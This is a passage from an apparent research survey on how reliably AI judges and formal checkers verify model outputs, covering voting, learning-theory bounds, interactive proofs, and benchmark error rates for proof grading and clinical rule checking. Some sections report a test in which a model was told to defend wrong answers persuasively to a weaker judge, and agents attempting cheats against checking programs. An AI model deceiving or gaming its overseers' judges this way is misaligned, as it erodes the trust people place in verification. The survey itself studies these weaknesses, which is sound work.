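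Majority voting can even make accepted answers less reliable. Suppose 20% of wrong answers are plausible enough that each judge accepts them with probability 0.6, while no judge ever accepts the other 80%. A single judge then has a false acceptance rate of 12%. A large panel almost always accepts the plausible ones, so its rate is close to 20%. If each judge also accepts every correct answer with probability 0.9, the panel accepts nearly all of those. If one answer in five is correct, 65% of the answers a single judge accepts are correct, compared with only 56% for the large panel. Iyengar proves that, in the limit of many attempts, voting lowers the reliability of accepted answers on a problem exactly when it multiplies the false acceptance rate by a larger factor than the true acceptance rate.

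Iyengar's data show both outcomes. On MATH-500, the judge accepted 1.05 times as many wrong answers and 1.03 times as many correct ones with nine votes as with one, so the extra votes did not help. On GPQA, the extra votes cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct ones, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by 1 to 5 percentage points.

### Training a judge with separate limits on each error

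Learning theory offers guarantees about a judge based on how developers train it. The judges in this theory read a solution step by step and accept it if they accept every step.

The basic result of Balcan and colleagues extends the argument about clean test records. Suppose a developer has |*H*| candidate judges and keeps one that makes no mistake on *m* labelled solutions. A candidate with an error rate above ε survives this with probability at most (1 − ε)^*m*, and there are |*H*| candidates that could be lucky. The survivor's error rate is therefore at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

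*m* ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

About 1,700 labelled solutions are enough to choose a judge from a million candidates with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1%. The theorem assumes that one of the candidates is perfect, that somebody marks the first faulty step in each wrong solution, and that later solutions come from the same source as the labelled ones. The paper describes the guarantee as "not secure against adaptive use".

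They therefore define a stronger kind of judge, which on most problems accepts no faulty solution, whatever its source. This guarantee also assumes that the developer is given a list of every correct solution to each training problem and that the set of possible reasoning steps is finite. The developer can then work out every possible first step away from a correct solution and train the judge to reject them all. Every faulty solution contains such a step, so a judge that rejects all of these steps rejects every faulty solution. Training this judge takes no more problems than before. On problems where the guarantee holds, searching for a faulty solution that the judge accepts will fail. However, a valid solution missing from the supplied list counts as faulty.

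If each problem has many correct solutions and the developer sees only one of them at random, the safe procedure is to accept only solutions that all the surviving candidates accept. This never accepts a faulty solution, but the general bound on the number of examples grows in proportion to |*H*| instead of its logarithm.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, drop the assumption about where solutions come from. Their judge faces an arbitrary sequence of solutions, possibly written to trick it, and after each verdict an expert reveals the first faulty step. The guarantee limits the total number of mistakes:

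- If the judge follows the majority of the candidates that have been right so far, every mistake eliminates at least half of them. A million candidates allow at most 19 mistakes.
- If it must never accept a faulty step, it has to reject whenever a single remaining candidate objects. In the worst case each false rejection eliminates one candidate, and a million candidates allow 999,999 mistakes.

The worst case arises when each candidate rejects a different solution and accepts everything else. But a judge that is allowed one false acceptance can accept every solution until it makes that mistake, which identifies the right candidate. For some tasks, a judge can be perfectly sound and still make few mistakes. In a river-crossing puzzle, for example, it can start with the moves known to be legal and add another whenever the expert corrects a false rejection, so it makes at most one mistake per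 legal move.

The same paper shows how such a judge could improve a weak model. If a model gets each step right half the time, its chance of completing 20 steps correctly is about one in a million. With a judge filtering the steps and the model retrying each one, the combined system usually finishes. It sometimes answers "I don't know", and its chance of returning a wrong solution has an upper limit that depends only on the judge's false acceptances and is zero if there are none. This is consistent with the ceiling on resampling because the judge here learns from the solutions that its own verdicts lead to. A judge that learns only from recordings of a perfect judge can fail badly, since its first false rejection may lead the model to behave in ways that the recordings don't contain.

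These theorems also assume that the candidates include a perfect judge, that an expert labels the training data, and that later problems come from the same distribution as the training problems. Nobody knows whether any setting of the weights would make a language model of a given size a perfect judge. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that the formula for *m* above would require about a trillion labelled solutions. The theory explains the trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections, but it doesn't certify any judge now in use.

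### Accepting only above a threshold

A more practical approach keeps the judge as it is and limits when to trust it. A developer collects answers already known to be right or wrong, has the judge score them, and picks a threshold above which few answers are wrong. Answers that score lower go to a person or a stronger model. If 300 independent answers above a threshold fixed in advance are all correct, the earlier calculation gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of such answers are wrong.

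Geifman and El-Yaniv proved a guarantee of this kind in 2017. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes two recent methods with related guarantees. E-valuator monitors an AI agent and limits how often it flags a run that would have succeeded. A method by Cho and Sun decides when a system that keeps revising its output should release it, and limits the chance of a release on tasks the system can't reliably solve.

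All of these are averages that depend on the labelled data resembling later use. A threshold set to limit the share of wrong answers among those accepted can fail even if the judge doesn't change, because that share also depends on *p*. If the questions get harder and *p* falls from 20% to 1% with the same *t* and *f*, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 69% to 8%. A strict threshold may also let very few answers through.

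### Checks that hold against every strategy

In an *interactive proof*, an idea from theoretical computer science, a powerful and possibly dishonest *prover* makes a claim, and a weaker checker questions the prover. The checker makes random choices that the prover cannot predict, and these choices alone guarantee a limit on how often a false claim is accepted.

The standard example is Rūsiņš Freivalds's check of matrix multiplication. Suppose a model claims that *AB* = *C* for three large square matrices. The checker draws a random list *x* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. The two always agree if the claim is true, and agree for at most half of all possible lists if it is false, whichever wrong matrix the model supplied. A false claim therefore passes five independent checks with probability at most 1/32, and twenty with probability at most about one in a million. For matrices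 with a thousand rows, each check takes about three million multiplications, while computing *AB* in the ordinary way takes a billion.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* extends this to a person who questions a language model and sometimes makes mistakes. Let *q* be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a check when the person carries it out correctly, and let *c* be the least chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

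1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The person multiplies these limits together as the checks pass, accepts once the product falls to a chosen level δ, and rejects at the first failure. The paper proves two theorems about this procedure.

The first limits the probability of accepting a false claim to at most δ, whatever strategy the prover uses and even if the rounds aren't independent. It requires *q* and *c* to hold in every round, after any conversation and for any response, including one that the prover has worded to confuse the person.

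The second concerns true claims and does need an honest prover. If the prover's reply is adequate with probability at least *a* in each round, and a correct check never fails an adequate reply to a true claim, the person accepts a true claim within *K* rounds with probability at least (*ac*)^*K*. The paper also allows *a* and *c* to vary between rounds. There must be enough rounds to reach δ. With *q* = 1/2 and *a* = *c* = 0.99, five rounds limit false acceptance to 3.3% and guarantee true acceptance at least 90% of the time. Twenty rounds limit false acceptance to about one in a million but guarantee true acceptance only 67% of the time.

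The acceptance formula still applies, with δ as the limit on *f*, and a user who keeps submitting new claims will eventually get a false one through. But δ is easier to lower than a limit based on a clean test record. Each extra matrix check roughly halves δ, while halving the other limit requires testing on twice as many wrong answers.

Checks with a known *q* are hard to find. The paper's example is a conference schedule that must meet a list of requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the list has 100 requirements, checking one at random catches a faulty schedule with probability at least 1 in 100. Reaching δ = 5% then takes about 300 random checks, so checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. A language model could carry out the checks only if somebody could bound its chance of passing a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses, and an average error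 rate doesn't provide that bound.

### A test with ordinary language models

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests the question-and-answer format without the guarantees. In its method, *Prover-Verifier Deliberation*, one language model, the prover, answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model, the judge, accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges its weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. An answer counts as trusted if the judge accepts it and the prover never changed it. Neither model has special training. The paper states that formal soundness and completeness don't carry over, because the judge can miss errors and reject good arguments, and that the method assumes an honest prover.

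The table gives results from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by the same three researchers. The results cover 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and 513 from Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert-level questions. "Accepted" means accepted without a change of answer.

| Prover and judge | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted | Right first answers accepted | Right before judging | Right among accepted |
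|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 76% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) | 77% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) | 96% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 19% | 15% |
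| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) | 42% | 59% |

On GPQA Diamond, acceptance was informative for the first two pairs. For the Gemini pair it added almost nothing, because the judge rejected many right answers and there were hardly any wrong ones to catch. (For the Claude pair, Sedoc and colleagues report a lower figure of 84% right among accepted answers, with more answers accepted.)

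On Humanity's Last Exam, the Claude pair's signal disappeared. The answers Haiku accepted were 7.1 percentage points less accurate than the rest. The 95% interval runs from 13.9 points less accurate to 0.1 points more, so the reversal could be chance, but a useful signal is very unlikely. Sedoc and colleagues think Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. The stronger pair's accepted answers were still 27.9 points more accurate than the rest overall, but in engineering, which had only 25 questions, they were 24 points less accurate.

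Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a vanishing gap can warn users, without an answer key, that the questions are too hard for the judge. This seems wrong, since calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are right, as they say in their later paper. A user with new questions sees only that the judge has accepted some of them.

Exchanging arguments also had no clear advantage over simply checking whether repeated answers agree. When Sonnet answered each GPQA Diamond question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those agreed answers were correct. A stricter version of the deliberation accepted answers to 65% of the questions, of which 89.9% were correct, and used somewhat fewer model calls. But the two methods made partly different mistakes, and the answers that both accepted were correct 96.3% of the time.

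The later paper adds a test with a dishonest prover. The researchers gave Sonnet the right answer to each GPQA Diamond question and told it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 such defences (6%), and 18 of 198 (9%) when Sonnet also knew that the judge was a smaller model and was told to keep its defence convincing. The difference could easily be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because Sonnet tends to make those on questions that are also hard for Haiku. Both rates also come from just two sets of instructions to one model, so they don't limit how often a prover could succeed by searching for arguments that Haiku accepts.

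## How accurate learned judges are on problems with known answers

To measure a judge's error rates, researchers need answers already marked right or wrong. They can mark short answers with an answer key and software with hidden tests, but they need experts to mark proofs. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues used more than 500 hours of human labour to mark the individual steps of mathematical solutions. Published false acceptance rates in such tests range from 2% to over 80%, depending on the judge, the problems and the model that wrote the answers.

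### Checking compared with solving

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* finds that language models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. Many people expect checking to be easier, as it is with factoring. The gap in accuracy appears in multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models accept correct solutions more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and they overlook small errors in solutions that are otherwise right. Giving them explicit criteria improves their accuracy.

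The result is odd because a model that can solve a problem can also check a proposed solution to it. If the problem has only one right answer, the judge can solve it independently and accept the proposed solution only if the two answers match. Its verdict is right whenever its own answer is right, so it should be at least as accurate at checking as at solving. A judge that does worse either isn't solving the problem afresh or is influenced by the proposed solution.

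### What makes an answer hard to judge

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters as both solvers and judges. Each model answered 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about texts, attempting each problem 64 times. Every model then judged a sample of the answers from all 15 models, half of them correct where possible, without seeing the answer key.

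Harder problems caused more false rejections but had no consistent effect on false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of checker errors, that one judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Case studies by Zhou and colleagues suggest that judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking. The judge's own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard problem, which leads it to reject a correct one.

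False acceptances depended much more on which model had written the answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. The researchers made this comparison only on problems that every model got wrong at least once, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because strong models tend to fail on harder problems. If the judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both models, its acceptance triples the odds that a Llama answer is correct and multiplies the odds for a Qwen3 answer by 1.1.

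A stronger model's errors are harder to catch. In the case studies, a strong model that makes an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, reasons consistently from there, so its solution looks correct. Weak models contradict themselves, and a judge can notice a contradiction without knowing how to solve the problem. To notice a missing case, the judge has to understand the problem nearly well enough to solve it.

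Judges may also share the strong model's mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that judges tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own reasoning. Checking worked best when the judge and the solver came from different model families. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to the same family, so shared mistakes could account for part of the 83%. But Zhou and colleagues saw the same trend with nearly every judge.

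Stronger judges did better overall. On problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve problems. On hard problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65% in mathematics, where guessing would give 50%, and barely rose in the other two areas. Filtering answers through a judge therefore helped weak and middling solvers most. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points on fairly easy mathematical problems. For Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest solver in that part of the study, the gain peaked at about 10 points.

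All these models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. The effect of solver strength probably still holds. Zhou and colleagues also found it with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Iyengar's 2026 results on reward models suggest the same effect.

Tests with artificial errors can overstate how accurate judges are, because judges catch some kinds of error much more easily than others. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests whether models can spot fabricated citations. Two of the models caught 87–94% of the fakes made by altering citation entries, but only 72–73% of those invented by a language model. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a fair test has to use errors made by the model that the judge will be checking.

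### Grading whole proofs

A proof usually has no final answer to compare, so the judge must follow the argument. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 1,300 proofs that five models wrote for 272 university-level problems in ten fields. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. Seven learned judges then graded the same proofs, using a rubric for each problem. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows for minor gaps in the write-up.

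GPT-5.2 Pro had the lowest false acceptance rate, but it still passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of them. False rejections were much less common, and DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate, at 12.3%. The experts passed 67.7% of all proofs and GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1%, so the experts must have failed about one in six of the proofs it passed.

Gonzalez and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as the best aligned on strictness because its overall pass rate, 72.2%, was closest to the experts'. A similar pass rate is a poor measure of accuracy, because DeepSeek-V3's two kinds of error partly cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the bad proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones.

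The judges also erred in different directions in different fields. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, probably because experts let authors skip routine steps. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

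The researchers also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric, which penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. Its correlation with the experts' scores barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67, and the researchers conclude that better instructions won't do much to improve judges. That conclusion is hard to draw from this experiment, because the experts never graded by the stricter rubric and nobody knows how much the scores should have changed.

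Judges look considerably better in Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*.

IMO-GradingBench has 1,000 proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems. An expert marked each proof out of 7, and a mark of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. In this test, the judges received a correct reference proof along with each proof to grade. The table compares three cheap open models from this test with three judges from QEDBench.

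| Judge | Test | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | QEDBench | 38% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | QEDBench | 40% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | QEDBench | 75% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IMO-GradingBench | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | IMO-GradingBench | 10% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | IMO-GradingBench | 28% | 5% |
| Majority of these three | IMO-GradingBench | 16% | 9% |
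| All three must pass it | IMO-GradingBench | 7% | 22% |

(The IMO-GradingBench rates follow from the precision and recall that Grayzel reports. The false rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick follow from their overall pass rates.)

The reference proof probably explains some of the difference, but the judges, problems and solvers differ too. Grayzel also compared the cheap models with expensive ones on 200 of the proofs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass or fail decision 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 85.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Failing every proof would have given 71.5% agreement. Grading the 200 proofs cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude Opus 4.7. Cheap judges seem to need the reference proof to match expensive ones. Grayzel reports that in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), where judges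 had no reference proof, cheap judges trailed the best models by about 10% in accuracy.

Giving a precise mark is harder than deciding between pass and fail. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad, producing 48 solutions with marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70, and without them none scored above 0.53. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 1.4 marks too many on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few.

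Grayzel credits Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues with reaching expert-level agreement in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* by giving reference solutions and marking schemes to a strong model. When Ospanov and colleagues tried the same grading prompt with four models, agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.64, so the result depends heavily on the model and the test set.

Ospanov and colleagues got better results with a different procedure. The model first writes a justification for each possible mark from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair these justifications are, one at a time, and an algorithm directs most of the ratings to marks that have been rated highly so far or have had few ratings. This raised agreement from 0.45 with a majority vote over 16 attempts to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 0.30 to 0.57 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B. The procedure only works with a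 reference solution and a marking scheme.

### Judges that reject too much

Some judges are too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The wrong answers were artificial, so the model may accept more than 2.0% of real ones.

The same can happen when a language model writes a program to do the checking. *VerifierBench* (October 2026) has 19 models write programs that check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these programs accepted 21–70% of valid solutions and rejected 79–96% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra came first overall. The worst results were on tasks where the program had to inspect the state an agent left behind. On average, the programs accepted only 28% of valid solutions to these tasks, compared with 79% on tasks where they checked an agent's tool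 calls. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs would have had a perfect score on the state-inspection tasks if the test had only counted successful cheats, because they let none of the attempted cheats through, but they accepted just 23% of the valid solutions.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli's finding that nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes comes from testing models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and their most common answer counted as correct.

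The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. On two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. It also won on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers, by 95.5% to 92.7%. (Knowing which judge is best requires an answer key, so a user can't simply switch to it.)

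Unanimous verdicts were more reliable than split ones, but all nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were still wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%.

Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and so did keeping only the best judge from each family.

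Judges built on models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. In September 2026 Hossain and colleagues reported an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers on RewardBench, about the same as between different Gemini models. The pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. The average between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. Mixing the two groups would therefore add more independent information, but would also include less accurate judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident mistakes of a different kind of judge, called a decision model.

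### Getting more out of one judge

Kwok and colleagues (2026) report that LLM-as-a-Verifier improved performance on several kinds of agent task. In this method, a judge chooses among several attempts by averaging over its possible scores, repeated runs and several criteria.

Suppose the judge gives each of two solutions a 60% chance of a 15, and gives the first a 40% chance of a 16 and the second a 40% chance of a 14. An ordinary judge would report the most likely score, 15, for both. The probability-weighted averages, called expected scores, are 15.4 and 14.6, so the first solution ranks higher.

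Averaging over repeated runs reduces random variation. The criteria split the question of whether the work is correct into simpler ones. For coding agents there are three: whether the attempt meets all the requirements, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. With *C* criteria and *K* repetitions, the final score is

*R* = (1/(*CK*)) × Σ *p*(*v*) × *v*,

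where *p*(*v*) is the probability of score *v* and the sum runs over all scores, repetitions and criteria.

Each kind of averaging helps a little. The researchers took pairs of successful and failed attempts from Terminal-Bench and counted how often the successful one scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance. Using the probabilities of 20 scores instead of one raised that rate from 73.1% to 77.5%. Going from one evaluation to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each additional evaluation helped less, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes on hard examples. Using a single criterion gave 75.2–76.4%, depending on the criterion, and combining all three gave 78.3%.

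One pair of attempts at speeding up a database query shows where the gain comes from. Over 100 runs, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times, tied 88 times and never preferred the wrong one. With expected scores on a 20-point scale, the judge was right 77 times and wrong 23 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties by coin toss would have given about 56 right choices, so the finer scores carry information, but they also turn some ties into wrong choices that look confident.

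To choose among many attempts without comparing every pair, the method first arranges them in a random circle and compares neighbours. Each attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any preference the judge has for one position. The method then compares the leading attempts with all the others. With 20 attempts and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of 190.

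| Benchmark | Task | Attempts to choose from | Average attempt | Chosen attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Command-line work | 5 by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 1 each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| MedAgentBench | Work with simulated patient records | 5 by Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 73.3% |

A perfect judge would have reached 92.1% on Terminal-Bench and 84.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, so this judge achieved 38% and 25% of the possible gain, respectively. Always using the best of the three models would have scored 76.8% on SWE-Bench Verified, 1.4 points (7 of 500 issues) below the judge.

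The improvement was larger in robotics. The judge had to pick which robot had made more progress on its task in each of 500 pairs of videos. The method was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% for the same model used as an ordinary judge and 81.4% for the best of three specialised reward models.

The judge in the two coding tests was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5. So a weak judge can help a strong model, at least when it sees a record of what the agent did and what the computer returned. But these results only measure how well the judge chooses between attempts. If every attempt at a task has failed, the method still picks one, and the results don't measure how often a user could tell that it had failed.

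Kwok and colleagues also suggest using the score to monitor an agent's progress. The score's correlation with the number of steps taken was 0.85 in successful coding runs and 0.77 in failed ones, so a rising score is weak evidence that a run will succeed.

### Answers unlike the test set

Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all published error rates come from fixed collections of answers. The QEDBench proofs were written by models from 2025, so GPT-5.2 Pro's false acceptance rate, 38% on those proofs, could be higher on proofs by a stronger model from late 2026.

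A new test would need reliable graders. Ospanov and colleagues' two experts gave the same mark to only 58% of the solutions, although they were within one mark of each other on 85%. When a learned judge disagrees with a human grade, the human may be wrong, so a judge that was better than the graders would look worse than it is.

New research often has no reference solution or marking scheme to give the judge. Ospanov and colleagues say their results don't cover the refereeing of new theorems, and Grayzel makes no claim about judging without a reference. In the study by Sedoc and colleagues, the weaker judge could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones on Humanity's Last Exam. Nobody would notice such a failure on an unsolved problem, because there is no answer key to check the judge against.

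## Formal checkers and learned judges tested on the same tasks

A few studies have run a mechanical check and a learned judge on the same outputs. Their results depend heavily on where the specification came from. A study that supplies the formal checker with a correct specification leaves out much of the difficulty of formal checking.

### Puzzles that GPT-4 could not check

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could improve its answers by criticising them. The problems were of three kinds: combining four numbers to make 24, colouring the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour, and planning how to rearrange a stack of blocks. In one set-up, GPT-4 judged each of its own answers, and its criticism went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In a second, ordinary programs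 judged the answers. One evaluated the arithmetic, another compared the colours of every connected pair of points, and a tool called VAL followed each plan step by step.

On most of the tasks, GPT-4's results got worse when it criticised its own answers, because it often rejected correct solutions and replaced them. Using the programs' verdicts instead brought large gains on every task. The amount of detail in the feedback hardly mattered, and most of the gain remained when the researchers dropped the feedback and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer. This is consistent with using a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, since each new attempt is then another chance to get a correct one.

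The experiment strongly favored the formal checkers. The researchers chose problems with short, exact specifications and scored verdicts by the same definitions of correctness that the programs used, so the programs could not do worse than GPT-4. Even these specifications leave room for mistakes. For example, a program that only evaluated the arithmetic would accept 12 + 12, whatever the four numbers were. GPT-4 was also judging its own work, and judges tend to miss errors that resemble their own. The experiment shows how much a perfect checker helps, and that a GPT-4 model from June 2023 was a far from perfect checker.

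### A solver and a newer model on clinical rules

Newer models can do much better. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compares the SMT solver Z3 with GPT-5.5 on 832 small sets of synthetic clinical decision rules, which contain no patient data. Each set comes with a safety property that its rules should satisfy. In one set, a rule blocks a dangerous drug for patients on blood thinners, but a higher-priority rule allows it again. Other sets cover a series of visits, and the property might be that a patient's need for social support stays on record until somebody deals with it.

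Z3 either returns a case that breaks the property or proves that there is none. For a series of visits, it checks all sequences up to a fixed length, and the software then tries to extend the proof to longer ones by induction.

| Checker | Violations missed, of 612 | False alarms, of 220 | Average time per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
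| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 10 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 43 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

Qwen3-8B's wrong verdicts were all on deliberately hard items. It did as well as GPT-5.5 on the rule sets meant to be realistic. Three doctors reviewed 30 of the rule sets. Their majority vote caught 16 of 20 violations, while Z3 and the language model caught all 20.

Z3 and GPT-5.5 had the same score, but only Z3's verdict that a rule set is safe covers every input. Trust in GPT-5.5's verdict rests on its record with other rule sets. It missed none of 612 violations, which would put its false acceptance rate below about 0.5% if the violations were independent and future rule sets resembled those tested. The violations probably aren't fully independent, because a few programs generated them all.

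The difference disappears when the verdict is that a rule set is unsafe. GPT-5.5 had to give an example of each violation, and every example broke the property when the researchers ran the rules on it. A user can run the same check, so they have to trust the model only when it finds nothing wrong.

This comparison was fairer than the one with GPT-4. One author, a doctor, wrote the properties, and both checkers were given them along with the rules. Neither checker had to write its own specification, and a mistake in the one provided would have affected both. The task still suited the solver, because the rules were already in a precise form and had few enough cases for the researchers to establish the right answers by checking every one. Larger rule sets would take the solver longer, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on them is unknown.

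The paper also translates parts of three published medical guidelines into rules. One guideline calls for urgent treatment in pregnancy when either blood pressure reading is very high (at least 160 for the upper or 110 for the lower). When a plausible error was deliberately introduced into the rules, "and" instead of "or", Z3 produced an example of a patient with one very high reading whom the faulty rules would leave untreated. But if the safety property Z3 was checking had contained the same error, Z3 would have proved the faulty rules safe.

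The solver's perfect score also depended on fixing a bug in the software around Z3, which at one point reported a rule set as safe when the solver had run out of time. Comparing the software's verdicts with known answers revealed the bug.

### Matching an answer key

A program that compares a final answer with an answer key is also a mechanical checker. The comparison is exact, but a match shows only that the two answers are equal. It doesn't prove that the reasoning was valid or that the key is right.

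*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a checking program with a language model on the 500 problems of MATH-500. The program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 52 correct ones. The language model accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones.

The paper reports these results as 0% false positives and 10.4% false negatives for the program, and 33.6% and 16.2% for the model, and Gupta and Joshi repeat the figures. These percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so the model's false acceptance rate and both checkers' false rejection rates must be higher. The model accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones, so at most 419 answers were wrong and at most 332 were correct. It therefore accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers and rejected at least 24% of the correct ones. If the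 program checked the same answers, it rejected at least about 16% of the correct ones.

The program had an easier task than the model. It only had to compare two expressions because it had the answer key, while the model saw only the problem and the solution and had to work out whether the mathematics was right. The lack of a key doesn't explain all of the model's errors, though. In one case, it accepted a response to a simple sum that miscopied the question and then printed empty answer boxes over and over. The program made a different kind of error. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the key gave the same number as a fraction, 448/15625.

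A model that has the answer key may check answers better than a program does. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that on one set of mathematical problems, rule-based checkers accepted 84% of correct answers and model-based checkers accepted 92%. The rule-based checkers also rejected more correct answers as the models writing the answers got stronger.

A matching program follows fixed rules, so its accuracy depends heavily on how those rules are set up. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematical checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers, though all of the answers were equal to the key. They also report that one checker accepts whole numbers that are off by one when the correct answer is 10,000 or more.

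One way to reduce false rejections is to check rejected answers again. *TinyV* (2025) does this by adding a small language model to a rule-based checker. Cai and colleagues report that *TinyV* found over 38% of the answers rejected by a rule-based system to be correct. But if the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer, every wrong answer goes on to the model, so the pair's false acceptance rate equals the model's, and the method is safe only if that rate is low.

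### Hybrids and the parts that stay learned

Three systems combine language models with formal tools. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews the actions of AI agents, *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge of mathematical proofs, and *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) checks students' proofs.

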